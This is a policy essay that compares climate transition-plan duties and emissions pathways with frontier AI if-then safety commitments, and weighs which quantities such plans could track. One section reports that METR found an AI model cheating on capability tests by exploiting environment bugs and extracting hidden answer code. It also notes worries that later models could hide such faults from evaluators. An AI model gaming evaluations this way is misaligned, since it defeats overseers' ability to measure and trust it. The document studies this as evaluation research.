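# Dated decarbonisation pathways and if-then AI commitments as models for a corporate plan duty

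## What a dated pathway and an if-then commitment each require

A plan duty is a legal obligation on a company to adopt, publish, carry out or update a plan for a named risk. The idea is most familiar from climate policy, where companies promise to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to stated levels by stated years. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published a different kind of plan. They promise that if a model proves able to do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through building a biological weapon, they will have certain protections in place before they train it further or release it. They seldom promise to lower a risk by a set date. A legislator drafting a plan duty for AI developers can borrow from both kinds of plan.

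A dated pathway is a series of targets of the form "by date *t*, quantity *q* will be at most *x*". An if-then commitment has the form "if a model reaches capability *c*, safeguard *m* will be in place before further training or deployment", where deployment means making the model available to users.

Filling in the blanks takes different knowledge for each commitment. Whoever writes a dated pathway must be able to measure *q* today and have a defensible reason for choosing *x*. Whoever writes an if-then commitment does not need to forecast when anything will happen, but needs a test that shows whether a model has reached *c*, and needs to know what *m* is, or at least what *m* would have to achieve. An outsider can check a pathway once its date arrives, whereas an if-then commitment may sit for years with nothing to check except whether the company is running its tests.

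### Dated pathways, from Paris to the company

In climate planning, the base year is the past year against which a company measures its cuts. The end date is the year of the final target, and interim targets fall due before then. Actions are the changes the company plans to make to meet these targets, such as new equipment or a different product range. Suppose a cement maker emitted 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in its base year and promises a 40% cut by 2030. Then *t* is 2030, *q* is its annual emissions, and *x* is (1 − 0.4) × 10, or 6 million tonnes. The limit depends on the base year as well as the percentage. If the company had chosen a base year in which it emitted 12 million tonnes, the same 40% cut would allow it 7.2 million.

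The numbers in such plans derive loosely from a temperature goal. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments undertook to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. No country or company controls the temperature, so governments had to translate the goal into quantities that somebody does control. The European Union did so in its Climate Law, which sets targets of cutting net emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030 and reaching climate neutrality by 2050. The European Commission then extended this approach to companies in its 2022 proposal for a due diligence directive. According to the proposal's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)71* (2022), both targets "require changing the way in which companies produce and procure", and the reductions needed vary between economic sectors. A company's *x* therefore can't be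 copied from the Union's 55%. Setting it requires judgement, and the law that followed left most of that judgement to the company.

### Article 22 as a model text

That law was Directive (EU) 2024/1760, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which the EU adopted in June 2024. Most of it concerns harm to human rights and the environment in a company's own operations and supply chains. Article 22 stood somewhat apart. In the wording that the EU's law database, EUR-Lex (2025), gives for April 2025, it required large companies to "adopt and put into effect" a transition plan, meaning a plan for bringing the business into line with a climate goal. The plan had to aim, "through best efforts", at a business model and strategy compatible with the 1.5°C limit and with the EU's own neutrality targets. It had to contain:

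- time-bound targets for 2030 and in five-year steps up to 2050, resting on "conclusive scientific evidence" and including, where appropriate, absolute cuts in the company's own emissions, those from the energy it buys, and those in the rest of its value chain;
- the main actions planned to reach those targets, including, where appropriate, changes to products and the adoption of new technology;
- an explanation of the investment and funding behind the plan, with figures;
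- a description of the part that the company's management and supervisory bodies play in it.

The company also had to update the plan every 12 months and describe its progress towards the targets.

In the sentence with blanks, Article 22 filled in *t* with five years (2030, 2035, 2040, 2045 and 2050) and left *x* to the company. It only partly specified *q*, because it required absolute emission targets only "where appropriate". It named no base year. A legislator who reuses the text therefore fixes the dates but leaves companies to choose the numbers, within the limits set by the reference to scientific evidence and the 1.5°C aim.

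"Best efforts" softens the duty further. Negotiators settled in December 2023 on an obligation of means, not of results, so a company would not have broken the law merely by missing its 2030 target. The test would have been whether it had really tried. The yearly update matters more under this standard than under a strict one, because successive progress reports would be the best evidence outsiders had of how hard the company tried.

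Drafters should not copy the directive's mismatch between supervisors' task and their powers. Article 24 gave national supervisors the general task of supervising compliance with Article 22, but Article 25, which set out their powers, mentioned only "the adoption and design" of the plan, not its implementation. National law had to set the maximum fine at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover. The directive's civil liability rules covered only failures to prevent or end the human rights and environmental harms dealt with elsewhere in the text, so nobody could claim damages under them for a missed climate target. A company that reported a transition plan under EU accounting rules counted as having adopted one, which reduced its paperwork, but it still had to put the plan into effect.

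### What is left of the EU duty

Article 22 never bound a company. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/1760* (2024) lists 26 July 2028 as the date from which the first companies had to comply, but the Omnibus I directive, Directive (EU) 2026/470, deleted the article in full before then. The EU published Omnibus I on 26 February 2026, and it entered into force on 18 March, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The current consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), goes straight from Article 21 to Article 23, and the supervisors' remit now covers only the due diligence duties in Articles 7 to 16. Omnibus I also limited those duties to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 and €450 million, and replaced the 5%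 floor under the maximum fine with a 3% ceiling. Article 22 is still useful as an example of drafting, but there is no record of how it worked in practice.

Under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, a separate law, a company must still report on its transition plan if it has one, but it need not draw one up. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), a briefing by another law firm, gives the directive's new scope as EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, along with some large non-EU groups.

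The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the Commission revised in July 2026, set the content of that disclosure. XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reports that the revised standards enter into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *CSRD Simplification Takes Shape* (2026) adds that companies may choose between the old and new standards for financial year 2026. The revision cut the mandatory data points by more than 60%, but the climate standard still requires disclosure of transition plans, targets and actions. Mondaq's *EU Commission Adopts Revised ESRS* (2026) describes a new requirement in the climate standard that a company be open about any targets in its plan that are not compatible with 1.5°C. The climate think tank E3G, responding to the draft, welcomed the Commission's decision to keep the core elements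 of the plan's structure. EU law therefore keeps a common format for a dated pathway but no longer obliges companies to have one.

Banks are subject to a separate rule, which Omnibus I did not amend. The 2024 revision of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires a bank's board to draw up plans with quantifiable targets for the financial risks that environmental, social and governance factors pose to the bank, including risks from the move to a low-carbon economy. The rule is meant to keep the bank sound, and a bank could satisfy much of it by lending less to exposed borrowers, without anyone's emissions falling. This makes it a poor model for a duty meant to protect people outside the company.

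Article 1 of the amended due diligence directive, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, leaves national law on climate protection untouched except for general due diligence obligations. On that wording, a national parliament could still go further and enact something like Article 22.

### If-then commitments

If-then AI commitments are newer than dated pathways and began as a voluntary practice. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, first proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea that year, gave the fullest early statement of the reasoning in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He defines the commitment much as above (if a model has capability X, mitigations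 Y must be in place) and adds the clause that gives it force, which commits the developer to delaying deployment or development if necessary so that the mitigations are ready in time.

An if-then commitment consists of a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a hold. In Karnofsky's worked example, the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

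Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but there are two ways to defeat this training. Users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get past the refusals, and anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, can undo the refusal training altogether. The commitment therefore requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot yet meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing development once there are signs that the threshold is near.

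The test is the hardest part to write. The ideal test, which nobody can run, would give capable people with no relevant expertise some money, basic equipment and the model, tell them to build the weapon, and compare their results with those of a control group without the model. Karnofsky lists substitutes, from most to least expensive. Laboratory trials can use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent. Trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model can show which steps are hardest, and the transcripts can then supply questions for automated tests. In 2024 most developers relied on chemistry and biology quizzes, which are cheaper still.

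A quiz of that kind is an easier task than the one that defines the threshold, so a poor score is evidence that the model is safely short of the threshold, while a good score proves little. Even a poor score can mislead if the testers failed to get the model's best performance. Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, which makes the safeguards due when tests suggest that the capability is fairly near, before it is proven present. An early-warning threshold is a lower level of capability set for this purpose, so that the developer can finish its safeguards before a model reaches the capability threshold.

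He prefers this form because companies and governments wanted to prepare for severe risks without slowing the technology needlessly, but people disagreed sharply about whether dangerous capabilities were close. An if-then commitment does not require them to agree. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, while those who think it is remote can expect to do little beyond testing for it.

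This persuasively explains why rival camps might sign the same document, but it understates how much work a developer must do early. Safeguards take time to build, and a developer that starts only when a test comes back positive will have to pause for an unknown length of time. In the primer, Karnofsky suggests that a company forecast when its models will reach the threshold and plan its staffing backwards from that year. He also quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. The company therefore still needs dates for internal planning, though it does not promise to meet them. Outsiders cannot tell from the commitment whether the work has begun.

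The policies that existed when Karnofsky wrote filled in the sentence to different degrees. OpenAI's barred the company from deploying a model that still scored "high" on a tracked risk after mitigation, and from further developing one that still scored "critical". Anthropic's set out a series of safety levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level required stricter security and misuse protections, and the company committed to pause if they were not ready. Google DeepMind's defined capability levels but did not match them to particular safeguards, which left *m* blank for the company to decide case by case. It was also less binding, since the company could respond to a warning by adding protocols, such as more precise tests, instead of stopping.

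Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, the general name for a frontier developer's policy on assessing severe risks and responding to them. Four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. (Anthropic has since rewritten its own, and California now requires large developers to have one.)

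The twelve companies' frameworks are not all if-then commitments. By METR's tally, all twelve describe safeguards on deployment and eleven describe security for model weights, but only nine set capability thresholds. Nine state conditions for halting deployment and eight state conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI have thresholds but provide for a halt only on deployment, and Magic has thresholds and a halt only on development. Naver and NVIDIA each provide for one kind of halt but set no capability threshold, and Cohere has neither thresholds nor halts. Cross-checking METR's lists shows that only six frameworks combined thresholds, a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing, deployment safeguards, security for model weights, and conditions for halting both development and deployment. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta,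 G42 and Microsoft.

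## Choosing the quantity the plan is tied to

A drafter has to decide what to measure before setting a date or a threshold. In a dated pathway this is the quantity *q* that has to fall, and in an if-then commitment it is whatever shows that a model has reached capability *c*.

Four tests help compare the candidates. A quantity is countable if two people measuring it separately get about the same number, and timely if the number is available before the company must decide whether to go ahead. It is within the company's control if the company's own decisions largely determine it. It is tied to harm if the danger to the public rises and falls with it. Carbon dioxide from a company's own sites passes all four tests fairly well, but none of the main candidates for AI does.

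### Tonnes and temperature

A company can work out most of the carbon dioxide (CO2) from its own sites from the fuel it burns and the materials it processes. The figure matters because of its link to warming, which the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, sets out in its Sixth Assessment Report. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 raises the global surface temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The relationship is close to a straight line, so:

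warming ≈ 0.45°C × (cumulative CO2 in billions of tonnes ÷ 1,000)

Between 1850 and 2019 people emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes of CO2, which on this estimate caused about 1.1°C of warming. The cement maker in the earlier example emits 10 million tonnes a year, which adds roughly 0.0000045°C annually. The same calculation works for every emitter.

Because warming follows the running total, it levels off only when net CO2 emissions reach zero, which is the physical reason many corporate pathways end with a net-zero date. Any temperature limit therefore implies a carbon budget, a fixed total that the world can still emit. A target for a single year does not fix a company's total. Suppose the cement maker must cut its annual emissions from 10 million tonnes in 2025 to 6 million in 2030. If it cuts by the same amount every year, it emits 38 million tonnes from 2026 to 2030. If it makes the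 whole cut in 2030, it emits 46 million and still meets the target. A drafter who wants the number to track warming should limit the total over the period as well as the level in the final year.

The linear link between emissions and warming holds for CO2, but companies usually report a combined figure that converts methane and other gases into CO2 equivalents. The IPCC notes that the choice of conversion affects when this total counts as net zero. Emitting less still reduces the danger, but not in strict proportion, because damage does not rise linearly with warming. The IPCC cannot rule out abrupt changes such as forest dieback or much faster melting in Antarctica, and it expects them to become more likely as temperatures rise.

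### Where corporate emissions figures mislead

Corporate accounts divide emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own sites and vehicles, and scope 2 covers the electricity and other energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from raw materials to customers' use of the product. It has 15 categories, including purchased goods, transport and investments, according to ESG Today's *GHG Protocol Outlines Proposed Changes to Scope 3 Reporting Standard*.

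Scope 3 emissions are hard for a company to control. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity, has validated climate targets for more than 11,000 companies. In the foreword to a new standard that takes effect in February 2027, SBTi (2026) admits that companies set targets in good faith and then found that their scope 3 emissions depended on thousands of suppliers and customers. The standard therefore asks for best efforts and lets companies leave out small categories and activities they have no practical influence over.

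Such exclusions are fair to the company, but they can mean that the measured quantity no longer reflects the harm. In *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, a NewClimate Institute critique, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) warn that some companies might leave emissions from customers' use of their products out of near-term targets altogether. If a gas boiler maker did this, its target would omit the emissions from the gas its boilers burn.

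Supply-chain emissions are also hard to measure. A company that lacks data from its suppliers may multiply what it buys by an industry-average emission factor. Its reported emissions then fall when it buys less steel, but not when its steelmaker installs a cleaner furnace. GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026), a progress report from the body that writes the accounting rules, proposes that companies split their scope 3 figures by type of data and cover at least 95% of the emissions the standard requires them to report. Companies that have some of their figures checked would also have to state whether each part is fully, partially or not verified. These proposals are still drafts, so if a law needs reliable scope 3 figures before the rules are final, legislators could write similar requirements into it.

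The other weak point is the intensity target, which limits emissions per unit of output. For scope 1, SBTi lets a company choose between a straight-line cut in absolute emissions, an intensity target that follows a pathway for its sector, and a plan to replace high-emitting equipment. Suppose the cement maker makes 12.5 million tonnes of cement and emits 0.8 tonnes of CO2 per tonne. If it cuts intensity by a quarter, to 0.6, and raises output by half, to 18.75 million tonnes, it meets a 25% intensity target even though its emissions rise from 10 million to 11.25 million tonnes.

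There is still a case for intensity targets. If a company's extra cement displaces cement from a dirtier rival, total emissions fall, but an absolute target would penalise the cleaner company for growing. However, the company's own figures cannot show whether its extra cement displaced a rival's or added to total emissions. A plan duty that allows intensity targets should at least require companies to state the absolute figure as well.

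Because the standard permits so many types of target, Hans and Mooldijk expect similar companies to set targets that outsiders will struggle to compare. Under the previous version, SBTi validated 1.5°C targets for both Shein and H&M, though Hans and Mooldijk consider the two companies' climate strategies very different in quality. They also know of little evidence that companies reduce emissions by setting targets for the share of their suppliers that have climate targets. They prefer targets for a particular activity, such as the share of zero-emission vehicles in a carmaker's sales. Such targets measure what a company does instead of what it emits, and AI plans could do the same.

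### Training compute

Among the quantities an AI plan could be tied to, training compute looks most like tonnes of CO2. It is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Developers can count it easily, control it completely, and forecast it before training starts, because they plan their hardware and running time in advance.

Training compute is only weakly linked to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes it as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves only a proxy for risk. Compute serves as a proxy because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable. But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can reach the same capability with less compute, and a very large training run may produce a model with no dangerous skill. The IPCC can estimate the warming from another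 billion tonnes of emissions, but nobody can estimate the harm from another 10²⁵ operations. One proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick. Perplexity is also easy to measure but only loosely related to harm.

Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that need closer scrutiny and basic precautions. The EU's AI Act uses it in much this way, classing general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk and placing extra duties on their developers. The US executive order in force when Koessler and colleagues wrote set its threshold ten times higher. A plan duty can use compute to decide which models the plan has to cover, but not whether a developer may release one.

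### Capability test scores

A capability test measures what a model can do, so it comes closer to the *c* in an if-then commitment, and its score is useful as a trigger. Many tests are quick to run, and a developer can repeat them during training. The developer has only partial control over the score, because it chooses how to train a model but cannot precisely choose which abilities emerge. A falling target would not make sense for most capabilities, since developers are trying to raise them.

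How reliable a trigger is depends on the scoring, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR uses the results to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means the time a person would need, not the time the model spends running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

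GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. By cheating, METR (2026) means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such attempts more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimate of the time horizon depended on what it did with them:

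| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which helps to explain the very wide interval. Counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to solve the tasks honestly.

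If a developer had promised to pause at 50 hours, it could continue under METR's standard method but would have to stop under either alternative. The commitment would need to state in advance how to score cheating, or the company could choose the scoring rule after seeing the results. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the commitment should specify those too.

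METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on expert judgement rather than the measurement, drawing on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. METR also observed the model reasoning about the test environment. It says it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer visible faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

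### Measured help to novices

Many of the worst risks depend on how much more a person can do with a model than without it, which researchers call uplift. A test score describes the model alone, but Karnofsky's ideal test, a controlled trial with novices, would measure uplift directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a harmless version of this trial in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026).

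The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

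Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. If a commitment had set its threshold at a doubling of that chance, the trial could not have shown whether the models had reached it.

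Other results suggest that AI may have helped modestly. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

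The low completion rates are the trial's biggest weakness. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had, by their calculation, only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a null result from it is weak evidence of safety.

It can mislead in other ways too. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and simplified tasks and did not have to obtain materials, so success would not have meant that they could build a weapon. But they were beginners at using AI as well as at biology, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

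The trial was also slow, beginning on 26 June 2025 and leading to a paper nearly eight months later, on 18 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while participants were still working, and the organisers added both. By the time the paper appeared, developers had released newer models that the trial did not cover. Trials of this kind are too slow to use in deciding whether to release a model, but they can show how far to trust the faster tests. This one found that models with strong scores on biology benchmarks gave novices much less practical help than one might expect from those scores.

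### Why developers "cannot rule out" a capability

Developers often report that they "cannot rule out" that a model has a dangerous capability. This can accurately describe the evidence, even if it sounds evasive. Suppose the threshold is *c* and the tests place the model's true capability between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The developer can rule the capability out if *u* is below *c* and confirm it if *l* is above *c*, but can do neither if *c* lies between the two limits.

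Quick tests used to keep *u* low because models failed them. This no longer works for biology, according to Anthropic (2026). Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and it notes that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and says that in such cases it has put the safeguards in place as a precaution.

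A commitment that applies when a model "reaches" a capability does not settle these cases. The drafter must choose whether the hold starts only when the evidence shows the capability, or starts unless the evidence shows its absence. While *c* lies between *l* and *u*, the developer may proceed under the first wording but must stop under the second.

### Estimated probability of harm

Tests can show what a model does, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A risk threshold sets that level directly, as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, the probability that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more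 than once in a billion flight-hours.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, then use them to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A risk model, which maps the steps that lead from a capability to harm, connects the two kinds of threshold. They do not think that developers can yet make release decisions by comparing a risk estimate with a limit.

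A simple example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose that novices make *n* serious attempts at a biological attack each year, that each attempt has a probability *p* of success without AI, and that a model multiplies this probability by *r*. Then:

added risk per year ≈ *n* × *p* × (*r* − 1)

Suppose *n* is 0.01 (one attempt in a century) and *p* is 1%. If a regulator allows an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the capability threshold is *r* = 2, meaning a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. If misuse filters deny the model's help to nine attempts in ten, *r* could rise to 11 before the added risk reached the limit. The calculation therefore links the capability threshold to the safeguard it requires.

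It also shows that the result depends heavily on how often novices are assumed to make attempts. If they make one attempt per decade instead of one per century, the threshold without filters falls from 2 to 1.1. A trial with 153 people is too small to distinguish a model that multiplies the success rate by 1.1 from one that gives no help.

Koessler and colleagues accept that this is the main objection. There is little data from past incidents. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. Choosing the limit also means deciding how to weigh lives against benefits, which people will dispute.

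They argue for risk thresholds because a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. The same risk threshold can also apply to different dangers, whereas capability thresholds for biology and for cyberattacks may tolerate very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. A developer that considers whether harm is possible but not how likely it is may also set its thresholds too low and hold back models that pose little danger.

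The indirect approach seems right for now. A company that has to estimate risk at every release can understate it each time. If the company instead uses the estimate to set a capability threshold, others can examine the assumptions before a particular model's release depends on them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit. The approach suggests that, under a plan duty, a regulator could also supply *n*, which a company has little means of knowing, while the company measures *r*.

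The law would have to define the baseline as well. A developer that compares its model with a world where rivals' models are already available will find that its own adds little risk. If every developer does the same, total risk can keep rising while each stays within the limit. Koessler and colleagues also want the limit to apply to the absolute increase in risk. Hong and colleagues' risk ratio is relative, and doubling the probability of a very rare event may matter less than slightly raising the probability of a common one.

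### The state of safeguards

The last option is to tie the plan to the safeguards the company has built to protect the public, such as filters on requests and answers, security for model weights, and monitoring. A company can check at any time whether a safeguard exists, and it can add one by spending money and hiring staff. For example, Anthropic reports that in May 2025 it activated stricter protections for some models, including filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the burden on its operations was reasonable.

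A company may wrongly count effort instead of protection. One example Anthropic gives from its current list of public safety goals is to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. It will meet that goal when the projects begin, even if its security never improves. Another is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that outperforms the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. This second goal is a better model for a drafter because it is a result the company could fail to achieve.

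Whether a safeguard is sufficient depends on what the model can do. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests might be enough for a model that knows little biology but inadequate for one that could guide a novice through every step. The state of safeguards is therefore tied to harm only if the plan also specifies which capabilities they must contain. The highest level of security is also not fully within a company's control. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which protection against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

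Because these quantities have different weaknesses, a plan can use them for different purposes. It can use compute to determine which models it covers, and capability tests to trigger a hold at a threshold set with the help of a risk model. Laboratory trials can check whether the results of the quick tests have been interpreted correctly. If the plan includes dates, they are best tied to the state of safeguards.

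| Quantity | Countable | Timely | Within the company's control | Tied to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 from the company's own sites | Yes | Yes; yearly figures suit a harm that builds slowly | Largely | Yes; warming is nearly proportional to the cumulative total |
| Supply-chain emissions | Partly; many figures are estimates | Yearly, but dependent on suppliers' data | Weakly | Yes, if the figures are accurate and complete |
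| Emissions per unit of output | Yes | Yearly | Largely | Only if growth in output does not cancel the gain |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes; known before training | Yes | Weakly |
| Capability test scores | Only with fixed scoring rules | Usually | Partly | Moderately; a high score may not mean practical help |
| Measured help to novices | Yes, but with wide margins of error | No; results take months | Partly | Closely, for misuse by novices |
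| Estimated probability of harm | No; estimates rest on judgement | Yes, but with little data to check them against | Partly; attackers and public defences matter too | Directly, if the estimate is right |
| State of safeguards | Mostly, if the target names a result | Yes | Largely, except for the highest levels of security | Only in relation to the model's capabilities |

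## Setting a dated pathway for emissions and for AI safeguards

Climate planners have far more practice than AI developers at turning a distant goal into dated steps. Their method has six parts: a base year, an end point, interim targets, actions, a budget and a yearly review. Most of these carry over to AI safeguards, but the budget does not.

### Building an emissions pathway

A company's plan to cut emissions should use a typical base year and state when the company will recalculate that year's emissions. Suppose a company emitted 100 units of CO2 in its base year and plans to halve that within ten years. If it sells a factory that emitted 20 units, its own emissions drop to 80, although the new owner may run the factory as before. Recalculating the base as 80 keeps the sale from counting as a cut and lowers the target from 50 units to 40.

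The end point of a decarbonisation pathway usually comes from climate science. According to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025), the world must reach net-zero CO2 in the early 2050s and net zero for all greenhouse gases about two decades later to have a realistic chance of keeping warming near 1.5°C. A ten-year target like this company's is therefore an interim step towards net zero.

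As with the cement maker, the final target does not fix the total. If emissions fall evenly from 100 to 50, they average 75 a year, and the ten-year total is 750 units. Suppose instead that the company stays at 100 for eight years and makes the whole cut, again evenly, in the last two. It emits 100 × 8 = 800 units and then 75 × 2 = 150, which makes 950. It has met the same target with about 27% more emissions. If *d* is the number of years the company waits before it starts an even cut, then:

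total emissions = 750 + 25 × *d*

Interim targets limit how long a company can delay cutting its emissions. With only a final target, it could in theory emit 100 units a year until the last day of year ten, a total of 1,000 units. Adding a target of 75 at the end of year five lowers this worst case to 100 × 5 + 75 × 5 = 875. A straight-line decline would total 750 units. With *n* equally spaced targets along that line, including the final one, a company could exceed this total by at most 250 ÷ *n* units without missing a target.

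| Targets over the ten years | Most the company can emit and still meet them all | Excess over an even fall |
|---|---|---|
| Final target only | 1,000 | 33% |
| Every five years | 875 | 17% |
| Every two years | 800 | 7% |
| Every year | 775 | 3% |

The deleted Article 22 set targets at five-year steps. Under such a rule, this company could meet every target and still emit a sixth more than an even pathway allows.

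A budget for total emissions addresses this problem. The company promises to emit no more than 750 units over the ten years and to reach 50 a year by the end. At each yearly review, it divides the remaining budget by the number of years left. If its emissions have stayed at 100 for four years, it has used 400 units and has 350 left for the next six years, an average of about 58 a year. To stay within the budget by cutting evenly from 100, it would have to reach about 17 by the end of year ten instead of 50. A reviewer can therefore see the effect of the delay in year four, six years before the final target falls due.

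A company can have good reasons to cut its emissions late. A cement maker rarely replaces its kilns, and its emissions may fall in steps when it does. An emissions budget lets it choose the timing, provided that it makes up for a late start with a deeper cut. But a budget works badly without interim targets, because a company can postpone its cuts until the remaining allowance is too small to stay within and then ask for a new one.

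Planned actions give reviewers something to check between target dates. If a company intends to replace a kiln in year eight, reviewers can ask in year five whether it has ordered the new one, which they could not tell from its emissions figures. According to NewClimate Institute, companies should also add targets for specific activities because their supply-chain emissions totals may not be comparable from year to year, as their business and market share keep changing.

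### What became of the targets for 2020

Some corporate emissions targets have already reached their end dates. In the 2025 *Nature Climate Change* paper *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes of targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target met | 633 | 61% |
| Target missed | 88 | 8% |
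| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

Of the companies that disclosed an outcome, 88% met their targets. Another 320 did not disclose one, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 61% to 92%. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the airline Finnair as an example. When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The company had by then set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

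Most of the companies that missed their targets kept quiet about it too. Lu and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports from 78 of the 88. Of these 78 companies, 26 acknowledged that they had not fully met the target, and only 16 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". The researchers found no press release about a missed target, and news coverage of only three.

They also found no significant penalty for missing the targets. Share prices, trading volumes, media sentiment, environmental ratings and shareholder proposals showed no clear reaction. Yet media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly when companies first announced the same targets, according to Lu (2025).

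A modest penalty could go undetected among 88 companies, and markets can hardly react to failures that almost nobody has heard about. Some companies may also have met their targets only because the targets were easy or because the pandemic reduced activity in many industries in 2020. The finding about disappearing targets is more robust because it depends only on whether a company disclosed the outcome.

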